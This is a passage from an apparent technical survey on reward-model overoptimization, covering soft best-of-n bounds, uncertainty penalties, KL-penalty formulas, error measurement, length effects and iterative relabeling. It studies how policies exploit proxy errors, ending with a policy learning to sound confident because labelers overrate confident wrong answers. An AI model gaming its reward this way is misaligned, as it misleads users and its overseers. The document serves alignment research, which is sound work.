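At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO does better with a weak penalty or long training, where DPO collapses. χPO still lost more than eight points when training continued at the stronger penalty, so it reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

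### Softer selection and caution about unusual responses

Soft best-of-n also draws $n$ responses but returns each with a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma \hat r}$. With $\gamma = 0$ it imitates the reference policy, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches best-of-n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, proved that for rewards between 0 and $R$ its divergence from the reference policy is at most

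$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\gamma R}}.$$

For $n = 100$ and $\gamma R = 2$, this is 1.9 nats, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100. It stays below $\gamma R$ for every $n$.

Their bound on the loss in true reward requires more than a small average error. It uses the tilted error

$$\varepsilon_\gamma = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\gamma e^2}\big],$$

where $e^2$ is the squared reward error. This equals the average squared error when $\gamma$ is close to zero and approaches the square of the uniform error as $\gamma$ grows. For a proxy with an error of 1 on 1% of responses, it is 0.017 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.54 at $\gamma = 10$. The bound adds three terms. The first is $\sqrt{\varepsilon_\gamma}$ times the sum of $\sqrt{C}$ for two policies, one that returns only responses with the highest proxy reward and one that returns only responses with the highest true reward.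 The second shrinks as $n$ grows, and the third is $\log C/\gamma$ for the second policy. Even if the best responses under each reward make up 5% of the reference policy's output, so that both values of $C$ are 20, the bound exceeds 1 in this example at every $\gamma$. For open-ended text, the single best response may be astronomically rare, which makes the bound far larger still.

The bound shows why softer selection can help when the proxy is poor, since a smaller $\gamma$ gives rare large errors less weight. In a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy and a language model as judge, quality fell at large $n$ under a weak reward model, and softer selection reduced the fall.

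*From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative because penalties on coverage treat all rare responses alike, including good ones. The paper's own method instead penalizes individual responses that look unfamiliar. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its prediction error is larger on unusual text, and the method selects the response with the highest proxy reward minus a multiple of that error.

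The supporting theorem represents responses as vectors and assumes that the true reward is a linear function of them, along with further conditions on the networks and the policy. Under these assumptions, the method's advantage over best-of-n grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$, and its shortfall from the best of the $n$ responses becomes negligible relative to that response's reward. Because the result depends on these favorable conditions, it gives no guarantee for a reward model whose errors are unknown.

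On grade-school math, the accuracy of best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $n = 512$. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at $n = 512$. On a set of varied reasoning problems that the small network had not trained on, the final accuracy was 1.7% for the reward model alone and 11.0% for the reward model with the penalty. Selecting only for familiarity gave 22.1%, which was higher than the accuracy with any adjustment of the reward model's scores.

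### Average error under a KL penalty

Since most developers use a KL penalty, it matters whether a small average error protects that method too. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived exact formulas for its optimum. They proved that the gain in proxy reward equals the penalty strength times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, $\lambda\,[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)]$. For any other reward, including the true one, the gain equals its covariance with the density ratio under the reference policy:

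$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(r,\; \frac{e^{\hat r/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\hat r/\lambda}]}\right).$$

A developer with true rewards for a sample of reference responses can therefore estimate the result of training before doing any, and use these estimates to compare candidate reward models. In the experiments, estimates of the proxy gain typically settled within 1,000 samples per prompt. They settled more slowly when the penalty was weak, because a few high-scoring responses then dominate the average.

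Errors enter through the factor $e^{e/\lambda}$, so halving $\lambda$ squares their effect. For bounded rewards, they change the true reward that training achieves by at most

$$C_\lambda \cdot (\text{standard deviation of } r) \cdot \varepsilon, \qquad C_\lambda \le \frac{e^{2R/\lambda}}{\lambda},$$

where $R$ is the largest size of either reward. Take $R = 1$, a standard deviation of 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At $\lambda = 1$ the change is at most 0.37, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ the bound is already 5.5. A small average error thus protects a KL-penalized policy only if the penalty is about as strong as the whole range of the reward.

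Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the same bound to explain why averaging several reward models helps. If the models are independent draws from the same training procedure, the effect of their individual errors shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share, and models that start from the same language model probably share many.

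They also measured how much proxy reward different methods obtain for a given KL divergence. On summaries and on safety, best-of-n with up to 10,000 samples came close to the theoretical maximum, while DPO and two reinforcement-learning algorithms stayed well below it. They did not measure true reward, but their results suggest that a developer who chooses best-of-n for its limited density ratio gives up little proxy reward at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n does require more computation, because it generates $n$ responses for every answer.

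### Measuring the average error

The bounds require the proxy's average error on the reference policy's responses, which a developer can measure directly. Suppose people grade one response to each of 10,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, and all the grades match the proxy scores. Then, with 95% confidence, the proxy is wrong on at most 0.03% of such responses, so the average size of its error is at most 0.0003. Best-of-100 sampling leaves the mix of prompts unchanged and makes no response more than 100 times likelier, so the average error on the responses it selects is at most 0.03. This calculation requires only one label per prompt and no assumption about tails. Real proxies are never this accurate. With an average error of 0.02, the same calculation would give a bound of 2, which is vacuous because errors on this scale cannot exceed 1.

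Noise in the grades inflates the measured error. If grades scatter around the true reward with a standard deviation of 0.2, a perfect proxy appears to have $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and the resulting bound on the error of best-of-16 is 0.57. Collecting several grades per response would separate noise from error but cost more. The guarantee also covers only prompts like those in the sample, and only on average. If the proxy is perfect on 99% of prompts and off by 1 on the rest, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 overall, but the guarantee does not limit the error on the bad prompts.

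A low training loss cannot replace this measurement. Suppose people prefer one response to another 99.9% of the time, and the reward model predicts 99.99%. This mistake adds only 0.0014 to the average Bradley-Terry loss, but it makes the predicted difference in reward 2.3 points too large. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that the reward error can be arbitrarily large even when the loss is perfectly minimized, because each comparison records which response won but not by how much. The problem is clearest when labelers always agree, because scaling up all the scores then lowers the loss without changing any ranking. If people's choices vary as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the difference in reward can be estimated from how often each response wins, but this takes a great many comparisons when one response is much better than the other.

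Even a tiny average error does not ensure a good policy if nothing limits coverage. Buckman and colleagues' bound showed that a single overrated response can completely mislead an unrestricted optimizer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reference policy writes that response with probability below $\varepsilon^2$, the response adds less than $\varepsilon^2$ to the average squared error. There are always text responses this rare, so no achievable test error rules out this failure.

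### Long responses

Coverage $C$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ is therefore vacuous once the KL divergence exceeds $2\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is 4.6 nats for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 9.2 nats for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

Token-by-token training can easily exceed this. For example, each token might add 0.1 nats, about the effect of shifting a choice between two equally likely tokens to 72% and 28%.

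| Length of response | KL divergence | Coverage at least | Error bound at least, for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1 nat | 2.7 | 0.16 |
| 100 tokens | 10 nats | 22,000 | 15 |
| 1,000 tokens | 100 nats | $3 \times 10^{43}$ | $5 \times 10^{20}$ |

The bound would be useful at 1,000 tokens only if $\varepsilon$ were below about $10^{-22}$. The KL bound grows much more slowly, to $14\sigma$ at 100 nats, but nobody can check $\sigma$ at that distance.

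Much of this divergence may be harmless. A policy that learns a different punctuation style changes a little at every sentence, and coverage counts each change in full even if none affects the reward error. If the error depended only on a few features of a response, such as its length and its final answer, coverage for those features alone would usually be far smaller. But calculating it requires knowing what the error depends on, and attacks on reward models keep revealing features that nobody had considered.

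Selecting among complete responses avoids the problem. The coverage of best-of-n is at most $n^2/(2n-1)$ whether the answer has one token or 10,000, because selection changes only the distribution of ranks. The bound for a quantilizer over complete responses doesn't depend on length either. But a 0.1-quantilizer that acts separately at each of ten steps can make a sequence of choices $10^{10}$ times more likely. According to MIRI, Taylor had already warned that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

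Length also affects how much improvement is possible. If a proof has ten steps and the reference policy gets each one right half the time, only one proof in 1,024 is correct, so a policy that writes only correct proofs has a coverage of 1,024. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the lower bound on the loss relative to a policy with that coverage is 0.8, so selection stays safe only by giving up most of the possible improvement.

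### New labels during training

One remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model during training. The bounds then use the current policy as the reference policy, so their error and coverage terms don't have to account for the full change from the original model.

Suppose training has ten rounds, and no round makes any response more than four times likelier. Over all ten rounds, a response can become $4^{10}$ times likelier, or about a million. With labels from the original policy only and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound on the final error is $0.1 \times \sqrt{4^{10}}$, or about 102. If each round starts with a reward model whose average squared error is 0.01 on the policy's current responses, the error at the end of any round is at most $0.1 \times \sqrt{4} = 0.2$. The true reward also rises in any round where the proxy reward rises by more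 than $0.1 \times \sqrt{3}$, or about 0.17.

The drawback is that this requires ten new sets of labels. Huang, Zhan and colleagues accept that collecting fresh feedback reduces overoptimization, but say it is costly and impractical in many settings. Each retrained reward model must also reach the same accuracy on text that may be harder to judge than the previous round's. Retraining on attack examples, as Bukharin and colleagues did, needs fewer labels but does not measure the average error on the policy's own responses.

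New labels correct only the errors that labelers can see. If people consistently overrate confident but wrong answers, the retrained reward model does too. Its measured error then stays small while the policy learns to sound confident.
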